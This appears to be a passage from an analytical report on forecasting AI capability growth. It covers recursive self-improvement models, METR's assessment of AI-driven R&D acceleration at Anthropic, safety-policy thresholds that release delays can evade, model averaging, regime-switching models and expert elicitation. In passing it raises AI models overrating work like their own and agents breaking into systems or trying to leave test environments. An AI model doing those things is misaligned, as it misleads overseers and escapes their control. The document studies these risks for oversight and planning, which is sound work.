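Here *g* is the growth rate of *A*, *a* is how strongly better AI raises research output, *b* is how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and *k* is a constant. If *a* is larger than *b*, growth accelerates even when the laboratory adds no people or computing power. If *a* is smaller, growth fades unless the laboratory keeps adding both.

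If *b* = 1, each doubling of *A* makes further improvement twice as hard. With *a* = 1.2, each doubling also multiplies research output by 2.3, so the growth rate rises by 15%. If one doubling took a year, the next would take about ten and a half months and the one after that about nine. In the model, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, though physical limits would stop this first. With *a* = 0.5, each doubling raises research output by only 41%, so the growth rate falls by 29%.

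Feedback from AI can speed up growth substantially without becoming self-sustaining. If *X* grows at a steady rate *x* and *a* is smaller than *b*, growth settles at *x / (b − a)*, compared with *x / b* if AI gave no help. An *a* that is half of *b* doubles the long-run pace, and an *a* that is 80% of *b* makes it five times as fast. A laboratory whose pace of progress has doubled may still be well short of runaway growth, but each further increase in *a* of the same size has a larger effect than the one before. The model treats *a* as fixed, but laboratories are handing more kinds of work to AI, which should raise it.

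Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham address the same problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 commentary in METR's *Notes*. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing their own successors. Whitfill and Cunningham discuss a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

### What the laboratories measure

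Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research and development (R&D) that Claude "leads", with people supervising. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out this measure and reports that the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure is too high if those models overrate work like their own, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

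The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If that work used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, output rises by at most 35%, plus any gain from Claude's help with the remaining work. Extrapolating the share is risky too, because the result depends on the curve chosen. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may carry out nearly all of it by the end of that year. But an S-shaped curve through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% in February 2027, while a straight line through the same two points reaches it in December 2027.

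Another measure is the volume of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. In a simple model of this kind, output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share. If coding has a one-third share and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. This calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions and his conclusion.

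Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, those who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

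Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects, though with older models. METR (2026) found that open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI in early 2025. In a later study, AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for new recruits, again with an interval that included zero. The true gain could be much higher, because the later study lost some of the developers and tasks that AI might have helped most. Outside these experiments, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before the Mythos announcement, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

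OpenAI describes its progress by the research tasks its systems can do. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both defined this goal and judged that it had met it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, a count that excludes failed tasks. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

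Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangers that call for stronger safeguards, also commits the company to a test of the overall pace of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the April 2026 version. Progress crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to its research, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain. The test's weakness is that nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

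Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of this danger rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports.

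### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of code and headcount, and internal surveys. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

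The 1.9 figure, which comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Combining this with its other evidence, METR judged that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had earlier cautioned that Mythos was a single data point and that extra training compute might explain it. METR's finding removes the second objection, which was a serious one. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but calls this number very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

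METR's team had not expected this result, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. They had thought overall progress was unlikely to accelerate because research has diminishing returns and depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. Most staff on the project came to accept the twofold estimate, though some disagreement remains.

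METR gives several reasons why the estimate could still be too high. Like the public measures, Anthropic's index favours checkable tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower. Factors other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks. Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. If the normal rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The choice of October 2025 as the dividing date also matters, because picking a date after seeing the scores tends to produce a sharper change.

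The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates have risen again recently, and progress on the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. Further automation could add to the acceleration. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

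Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors a roadmap for going faster. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it model access and usage credits. Its headline findings do not verify how Anthropic divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's own figure of about 6% for safety, given earlier, therefore lacks outside confirmation, and a funder would particularly want to know whether safety work is keeping pace.

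On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the company's August report. It agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Such a threshold evidently gives limited protection when the company that set it also decides whether its models have crossed it.

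### Whether the feedback sustains itself

METR's figures allow a rough calculation with the growth model above. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace in the 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone raised progress to about 1.72 times its earlier rate. Setting *b / (b − a)* equal to 1.72 implies that *a* is 42% of *b*. Replacing 1.9 with 1.3 and 3 gives 19% and 62%, respectively. On these numbers, the feedback is substantial but not self-sustaining.

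However, the calculation assumes that growth has settled at its new rate. A laboratory in the early stages of a runaway could also record a doubling before speeding up further, so a single ratio is not enough to tell the two cases apart. In a runaway, the growth rate would have to keep rising without a matching rise in staff or computing power. METR's observation that some growth rates have recently risen again is therefore more worrying than the twofold estimate, although the size of those rises is not public.

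Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), published before METR's assessment, he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, Anthropic's benchmark scores overstate how much its models have improved at the work that drives the loop, and *a* is smaller than the calculated value.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". McCandlish was more cautious, agreeing that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but saying it was hard to say exactly how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The evidence supports a large speed-up at one laboratory, on work whose results can be checked. Testing Amodei's claim about the whole industry would require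 similar access to the other laboratories.

### Deciding that the trend has broken

The laboratories' safety policies have different rules for recognising acceleration. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

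Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard that is compatible with all three and requires progress of at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. They chose three months by comparing the extra progress that the numerical rules require. A year at twice the trend rate gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress, and so do three months at five times the trend rate, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12.

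To apply the rule, an auditor first estimates the company's baseline rate, *r₀*, from its ECI scores over a fixed period, such as 2024. The period has to be fixed because a baseline that kept moving would absorb a gradual acceleration. The auditor then compares the company's latest record-setting model with an earlier one that came out at least three months before:

*r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)*

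where *C* is a model's score and *t* is its release date. The model has broken the trend if *r / r₀* is at least 5.

Mythos Preview did not meet this standard. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026, and Opus 4.5 had scored 145 134 days earlier, an increase of 43.6 points a year. For the baseline, Anterola and colleagues used the 16 points between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 357 days apart, which gives 16.4 points a year. The first rate is 2.66 times the second. Comparing Mythos with the more recent Opus 4.6, which the three-month requirement excludes, gives a ratio of 3.29. Because these periods are so short, a three-point error in Mythos's score would change its rate by about 8 points a year, or half the baseline.

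The rule would also fail to detect the kind of acceleration that METR found. At 1.9 times the trend rate, a company gains almost 11 months of extra progress in a year, close to the 12 months that Anterola and colleagues used to set their threshold. It could continue at that pace for a decade without triggering the rule, which requires five times the trend rate. A limit on total progress beyond the baseline would detect both a short burst and a long, steady acceleration.

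Even a correct alarm would not show what caused the speed-up. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether progress on benchmarks of AI research ability has also sped up, and whether the company has changed how much computing power it uses. They also argue that faster progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because it brings other AI dangers sooner. The alarm would also come late, because it measures progress made before the new model could contribute to research.

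### Pauses and withheld releases

If the delay between training a model and releasing it is constant, public scores rise at the same rate as internal ones, but later. If the delay lengthens, public scores rise more slowly. When internal capability rises by *r* points a year and the delay grows by *d* years each year, public scores rise by *r × (1 − d)* points a year. Suppose a laboratory gains 30 points internally over a year while its release delay grows from two months to six. Outsiders see only eight months of progress in that year, or 20 points. When the delay shrinks again, public scores rise faster than internal ones, and an observer may mistake the catch-up for an acceleration in research.

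Release delays can also hide a break in the trend. On the baseline Anterola and colleagues used for Mythos, a gain of 20.5 points in three months would be five times the normal rate. If the company held the model back for another three months, the measured rate would halve and would not trigger the alarm. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to date a model from when it becomes available internally, which may require outside audits.

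A pause's effect on a laboratory's internal progress depends on what the laboratory stops. If it only withholds a release, its researchers can keep using the model and the feedback loop continues. If it stops training new models, researchers can still use existing ones to find improvements, and the next training run may incorporate several months of them at once. The loop weakens only if the laboratory also restricts the use of AI in research. In all of these cases, outside observers would see only a period without a new record.

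The distinction matters for safety spending because withholding a model from release limits public misuse but does little to stop it from causing harm from inside the laboratory. Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October 2026, around the time Amodei called for the industry to slow down. If public scores level off after such a call, forecasters should find out what the laboratories have stopped doing before treating the plateau as support for the sigmoid hypothesis.

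## Averaging several models and allowing for changes of regime

Several curves fit the record of AI capability about equally well but give very different forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off to METR's task results. It estimates when the frontier will reach a time horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding. The average date is December 2029 for the quadratic, June 2030 for the power law and July 2032 for the straight line. The curve that levels off almost never reaches 125 years.

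Choosing only the best-fitting curve hides this disagreement. Model averaging keeps all the curves and gives each a weight. A regime-switching model instead allows progress to shift between several speeds.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging weights each model's forecast by the model's probability given the data:

*P(y | D) = Σᵢ P(y | Mᵢ, D) × P(Mᵢ | D)*

Here *y* is the quantity to forecast, *D* is the data and *Mᵢ* is the *i*th model. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

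*P(Mᵢ | D) ∝ P(Mᵢ) × P(D | Mᵢ)*

*P(Mᵢ)* is the prior probability, or how likely the analyst thought the model was before seeing the data. *P(D | Mᵢ)* is how probable the data are under the model, averaged over all the parameter values it allows. A flexible curve can produce many different records, so it usually gives any particular one a low probability. The formula therefore penalises flexibility without a separate rule for doing so.

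This average is hard to calculate, but exp(−BIC/2) approximates it up to a constant factor, where BIC is the score that penalizes extra parameters. If two models have equal priors, a BIC gap of 2 gives odds of exp(1), or 2.7 to 1, for the model with the lower score. A gap of 6 gives odds of exp(3), or 20 to 1. Suppose that, when fitted to data on 15 AI models, a line with a breakpoint has half the squared error of a straight line. Its BIC is then lower by about 5, which gives odds of 12 to 1 in favor of the break. An analyst who initially thought a break was a quarter as likely as a steady trend would cut those odds to 3 to 1.

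BIC can only compare models fitted to the same data. METR's doubling times of 207 and 89 days come from different periods, so BIC cannot provide weights for them. Anyone who averages them has to choose the weights by judgment.

### A two-year forecast from three trends

Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The table projects that horizon 24 months ahead, using three of the doubling times from the earlier section and giving half the weight to the middle one.

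| Doubling time | Weight | Horizon in February 2028 | Contribution to the arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 25% | 138 hours | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 50% | 770 hours | 385 hours |
| 89 days | 25% | 3,500 hours | 885 hours |

The arithmetic mean is about 1,300 hours. The fastest trend has a quarter of the weight but contributes about two-thirds of this mean, because its forecast is about 26 times that of the slowest trend. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the fastest trend to the middle one lowers the mean by about 280 hours, while moving the same weight from the slowest trend to the middle one raises it by only about 60 hours.

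The geometric mean averages the number of doublings (here 5.9) and gives about 730 hours. This is close to the middle trend, so it barely reflects the one-in-four chance of a horizon nearly two work years long. The arithmetic mean would suit a funder whose losses rose in proportion to the horizon, and the geometric mean would suit one whose losses rose by the same amount with each doubling, but few safety decisions fit either description.

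A full probability distribution is more useful than either mean, and it can include the error within each trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Over 24 months, a 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 1,360 hours at the fast end of that interval and 280 hours at the slow end. Even a forecaster who was sure of the trend's shape and of which period to fit it to would face this nearly fivefold range.

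Suppose the error in each of the three forecasts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. The combined distribution then gives a 24% chance that the horizon in February 2028 exceeds a work year of 2,000 hours, a 16% chance that it is below a work month of 167 hours, and a 60% chance that it falls in between. If a funder is considering a monitoring method that will fail once AI can complete year-long projects unaided, the method has a 24% chance of failing within two years. The added error also raises the arithmetic mean to about 1,660 hours, while the geometric mean stays at 730.

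For some combinations of models, the mean is infinite or doesn't exist. Giving a hyperbola a weight of even 1% makes the arithmetic mean infinite from the date when that curve diverges. If the levelling curve never reaches a 125-year horizon, the average date for reaching it is undefined. An analyst can still calculate the probability of reaching 125 years by 2035, and usually a median.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the forecasts share, such as a wrong starting point. METR (2026) considered a correction to its method that might lower frontier horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction would lower all three forecasts and both means by 30%.

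New evidence changes the weights, though often slowly. Seven months after Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Astra had a reported horizon of about a 40-hour work week. The slow, middle and fast trends imply 24, 40 and 62 hours for that date. With the same one-doubling error, Bayes' rule changes the weights from 25%, 50% and 25% to about 21%, 56% and 23%. The middle trend was almost exactly right, but it gains only six percentage points because the measurement is so noisy that a 40-hour result was also plausible under the other two.

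### When the weights mislead

Bayesian model averaging gives correct probabilities if one of the models is true and the priors are reasonable, but nobody thinks AI progress exactly follows a straight line or a hyperbola. As data accumulate, the method puts nearly all the weight on whichever model is closest to the truth, even if that model is poor. If the closer of two wrong models gains 0.1 in log-likelihood with each data point, then starting from even odds, it is favored 4.5 to 1 after 15 points and about 400 to 1 after 60, although its forecasts are no better than before.

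Weighting models by how well they fit past data can produce far too much confidence. The BIC formula gives odds of about 46 million to 1 for Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid over METR's exponential, using the squared errors they reported, 15 AI models and one extra parameter for the sigmoid. Later AI models soon passed the sigmoid's ceiling. The comparison was also unfair, and the BIC formula has no check for that.

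Flexible curves risk overfitting, or matching the noise in past data as well as the trend. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), kept the two-parameter exponential, citing its sample of only 12 frontier models.

Even on held-out data, a score that adds up results from many task attempts has sampling error, and converting score differences directly into odds ignores it. In the analysis of four curves, the held-out scores differ by at most about six log points. Converting a six-point difference directly would give odds of 400 to 1, but the analysis treats the four fits as equally good.

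An analyst who treats related observations as independent will also give too much weight to the models that fit best. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The tasks belong to 79 families, and results are correlated within a family and across one system's repeated attempts at the same task. If the correlation between attempts is *ρ*, then *n* attempts are worth *n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)* independent ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, six attempts are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

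Successive record-setting models are probably related as well. Models from one company share data, methods and staff, and a model joins the record series only if it beats the previous best. In the earlier example, the odds favoured the line with a breakpoint by 12 to 1, assuming the 15 models were independent. If those 15 carry only as much information as seven or eight independent ones, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1.

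Nguyen and Fithian also found a problem that affects every trend in METR's horizons. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1. Horizon trends therefore probably exaggerate progress in 2023 and 2024 relative to later years, and averaging different curves fitted to the same horizons does not correct this.

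### Stacking and equal weights

Stacking bases the weights on how well the models forecast, and it judges the combination instead of each model separately. As in Epoch AI's test, the analyst repeatedly forecasts later data from earlier data, but records the probability that each model gave to the next result. The stacking weights are those that maximise

*Σₜ ln( Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(yₜ) )*

where *pᵢ(yₜ)* is the probability density that model *i* gave to result *t* in advance, and the weights *wᵢ* are non-negative and add up to 1. If one trend is usually too slow and another too fast, stacking can keep both, because together they cover results that either would miss. Bayesian averaging would eventually drop one of them.

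Epoch AI has therefore done much of the work that stacking requires, although it ranked its eight curves instead of averaging them. To test the rankings, it removed one observation, or one short stretch of data, at a time. A curve joined the best-performing set if it beat the overall leader in at least 5% of these trials. Because several curves scored nearly as well as the leader, stacking weights could change a lot after one new release.

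Equal weights avoid this instability and often make the error only slightly larger than the best weights would. Suppose two forecasts of next year's ECI have independent errors, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 points. The best weights are 69% and 31%, which give a combined error with a standard deviation of 1.66 points. Equal weights give 1.80, only 8% more. An analyst who has seen three or four past forecasts from each source could easily misjudge which is more accurate. Swapping the best weights gives 2.17, which is worse than using the better forecast alone.

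Economic forecasters have often found that a simple average is hard to beat with estimated weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. Estimated weights look more promising in weather forecasting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that Bayesian averaging gave well-calibrated weather probabilities and narrower prediction intervals than the unweighted set of models.

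The difference probably has much to do with the amount of feedback. Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but a six-month forecast of AI capability allows only two non-overlapping tests a year, or about five since January 2024, the earliest date from which Epoch AI forecast METR's horizons. AI forecasting is closer to economics in this respect, so weights estimated from past scores deserve little trust.

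Equal weights, however, favour whichever type of curve the analyst includes most often. Five of Epoch AI's eight curves accelerate smoothly, so equal weights would give smooth acceleration 62.5% of the total before anyone looked at the data. A better approach is to group similar curves and give each group the same weight. With one group each for steady growth, a change of slope, smooth acceleration and levelling off, smooth acceleration would get 25%. The analyst can then shift some weight towards groups that have forecast well.

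Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that agreement between models with different assumptions should increase confidence. Such agreement is weak reassurance if all the models rely on METR's tasks. They also suggest that two models may give very different estimates of the danger and still rank the available interventions in the same order. This is more useful for safety budgets, because the ranking may be all a funder needs to know.

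### Hamilton's regime-switching model

All the curves so far follow one fixed rule into the future. A line with a breakpoint in April 2024, where Ho and colleagues put it, changes slope only once. In *Regime-Switching Models* (2005), the economist James Hamilton objects to treating breaks this way because nobody could have predicted such a change with certainty. A forecasting model should therefore include the chance of a change, and usually the chance that it reverses.

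His solution, which he applied to US recessions in Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, is a regime-switching model, also called a Markov-switching model. Applied to yearly growth in AI capability, a simple version is

*yₜ = m(sₜ) + εₜ*

where *yₜ* is growth in year *t*, *sₜ* is a hidden state, *m(sₜ)* is average growth in that state and *εₜ* is random noise. The state can change each year with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A transition matrix lists them.

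| State this year | Chance of fast next year | Chance of slow next year |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (15 ECI points a year) | 80% | 20% |
| Slow (8 ECI points a year) | 10% | 90% |

The slow and fast speeds are close to Epoch AI's estimates for the periods before and after April 2024. The probabilities are invented for the example. Suppose there is a 90% chance that progress is now fast. The chance that it will be fast next year is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. Expected growth next year is 0.73 × 15 + 0.27 × 8, or 13.1 points.

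Nobody observes the state directly, so the forecaster infers it from growth, a step called filtering. If *q* is the predicted chance of the fast state, the chance after observing growth *y* is

*q × f_fast(y) / [q × f_fast(y) + (1 − q) × f_slow(y)]*

where *f_fast(y)* and *f_slow(y)* are the probability densities of that growth in each state. Suppose growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3 points. If next year brings 11 points, the chance that the year was fast falls from 73% to only 65%, because 11 is plausible in either state. If it brings 8 points, the chance falls to 15%. The forecaster then uses the new figure to predict the following year.

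For forecasts further ahead, Hamilton (2014), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives a formula that in this example becomes

*expected growth in k years = 10.3 + 0.7ᵏ × (14.3 − 10.3)*

Here 14.3 is expected growth given a 90% chance of being in the fast state now, and 10.3 is the long-run average. The 0.7 is the difference between the chance of being fast next year if the current state is fast (80%) and if it is slow (10%). Expected growth falls to 12.3 points in the second year and 11.7 in the third, for a three-year total of about 37, compared with 45 if the fast trend continued. The decline comes entirely from the invented switching probabilities, so it is not evidence that AI progress will slow.

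Economists can estimate such probabilities because the US has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. In quarters that the official dating committee counted as expansions, the economy grew at an average annual rate of 4.5%, and it stayed in expansion the next quarter 95% of the time. Hamilton got similar values by fitting his model to GDP data alone. The model's recession probabilities have also matched the official dates very well out of sample.

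### One break and the speeds nobody has seen

The AI record contains one apparent break in about four years. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, and the analyst starts from a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to add little information, the 90% interval for the rate runs from 0.04 to 0.98 breaks a year. Across that interval, the chance of at least one break in the next year ranges from 4% to 62%.

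There is even less evidence about how long the fast state lasts, because nobody has yet seen it end. *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (2026) uses Beta distributions to represent uncertainty about the probability of staying in each state. If every value is equally likely at first, two full years without leaving the fast state give an average staying probability of 75% and a 90% interval from 37% to 98%. In the example, next year's expected growth changes from 13.1 points to 10.4 at the low end of that interval and 14.3 at the high end. A forecaster can include this uncertainty by drawing switching probabilities, then a state, then growth, thousands of times.

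It is also hard to test whether the data support two states rather than one. If there is only one state, the switching probabilities have no true value to estimate. Hamilton explains that the usual likelihood-ratio test and BIC then lose their mathematical justification. The weight exp(−BIC/2) is therefore unreliable for comparing a regime-switching model with a straight line. He lists comparing the models' forecast accuracy as one alternative, but that again requires more data than AI forecasters have.

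A switching model can still guard against overreacting to an apparent break. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method typically detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months under moderate noise. But false alarms are so common that an alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to only 23%.

Two searches of a large preprint archive found no study that fits a Markov-switching model to frontier AI capability. The searches did not cover blogs, news or journal papers that were never posted as preprints, so such a study may exist elsewhere. The closest published work fits lines with a single breakpoint, or separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. These fits describe a past change but don't estimate the chance of another.

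The model can only estimate growth rates that have already occurred. This is its most serious limitation for safety planning, and more data would not fix it. In the example, expected growth always stays between 8 and 15 points a year, but if the public index followed METR's estimate for Anthropic, it would grow by nearly 30. Adding a third state with growth of 30 points a year and a 10% chance of entering it next year would raise next year's expected growth from 13.1 to 14.8 points. Adding a state with no growth and the same 10% chance would lower it to 11.8. A self-sustaining speed-up wouldn't fit any state with a fixed average growth rate, because its growth rate would keep rising.

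A switching model can also include a yearly chance of another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. With only one past example, there is little evidence about that chance and almost none about how fast progress would be afterward, so the analyst has to estimate both by judgment.

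## Asking experts for probabilities

Many numbers, such as the chance of another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, can't be estimated from the record of AI progress. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such numbers, in which experts state probabilities and an analyst combines them. Unlike an ordinary poll, it is designed to control how the experts understand the question, express doubt and influence each other. This takes a lot of time, and most AI forecasts come from quicker surveys that leave out several of the steps.

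### The procedure

The analyst starts by writing a question that will have a definite answer, so that two people who disagree about AI can agree afterwards on whose forecast was closer. "When will AI become dangerous?" is too vague for this. The analyst could instead ask "What will be the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2027?", but must also say how the question will be settled if Epoch AI rescales the index.

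Next, the analyst recruits experts, often five to twenty, with different backgrounds and views. They train on practice questions to learn how often the truth falls outside ranges they felt sure of. Most people's ranges are too narrow at first.

Each expert then gives quantiles instead of a single number. For the ECI question, an expert might give a 5% quantile of 175, a median of 187 and a 95% quantile of 205. This expert sees a one-in-twenty chance of a score below 175 and the same chance of one above 205. Asking for the low and high values first helps, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For a yes-or-no event, the expert gives a probability instead.

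The experts compare their answers and reasons, and often find that they had read the question differently. They then answer again in private, and the analyst combines the second set of answers.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts stay anonymous and answer over several rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. After each round, they saw their peers' reasoning. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But people drift towards the group's answer without learning anything new, so agreement in the third round is weak evidence that the group is right.

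In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first researches the question alone and gives a private estimate. The experts then discuss the results with a facilitator, and each gives a second private estimate. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to reach a consensus. The analyst usually takes a simple average of the second estimates.

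Neither method checks whether an expert is any good at giving probabilities. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model does, by adding test questions whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, and the experts don't. Suppose each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for *N* test questions. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Write *pᵢ* for these expected shares and *sᵢ* for the shares observed. The mismatch is

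*D = 2N × Σᵢ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)*

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, for informativeness, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Here are three invented experts who each answered 20 test questions.

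| Expert | Truths in each of the four ranges | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 65% |
| B | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 0.27 | 2 | 35% |
| C | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 0.0009 | 3 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but the true answer fell outside nine of them. Even without a cut-off, C's weight would be about 0.2%. Narrow ranges therefore raise an expert's weight only if the expert's test answers justify them.

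The scores also depend partly on luck. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any calibration score between 0 and 1, so with a cut-off of 0.05, the analyst would wrongly exclude about one such expert in twenty. Two equally good experts can get very different weights. As with averaging models, equal weights are a sensible choice unless the test is long.

### Test questions for AI

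Good test questions for AI experts are about quantities that somebody will measure within months. Examples are the ECI score of an AI laboratory's next model, its 80% time horizon on METR's suite, or the UK AI Security Institute's ratings of how feasible AI-written laboratory protocols are. Experts can also predict the unpublished results of experiments. For example, METR could have asked other researchers to predict the results of its experiments with open-source developers before publishing them.

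Questions about longer periods are less useful as tests. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. That forecast can be fairly tested in 2030, which is too late to help set this year's weights. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

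These questions also don't fully test what funders want to know. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may understand little about how a model would behave unsupervised or how a government would respond to an accident. Questions about early warning signs are more relevant. An analyst could ask whether a laboratory will report within six months that one of its agents broke into another organisation's systems, or how often a new model will try to leave its test environment. Even good answers would be of little help in judging whether such events lead to catastrophe.

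### The main forecasts of general AI

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The group's 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two venues. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were asked to judge whether this was feasible, not whether it had been adopted.

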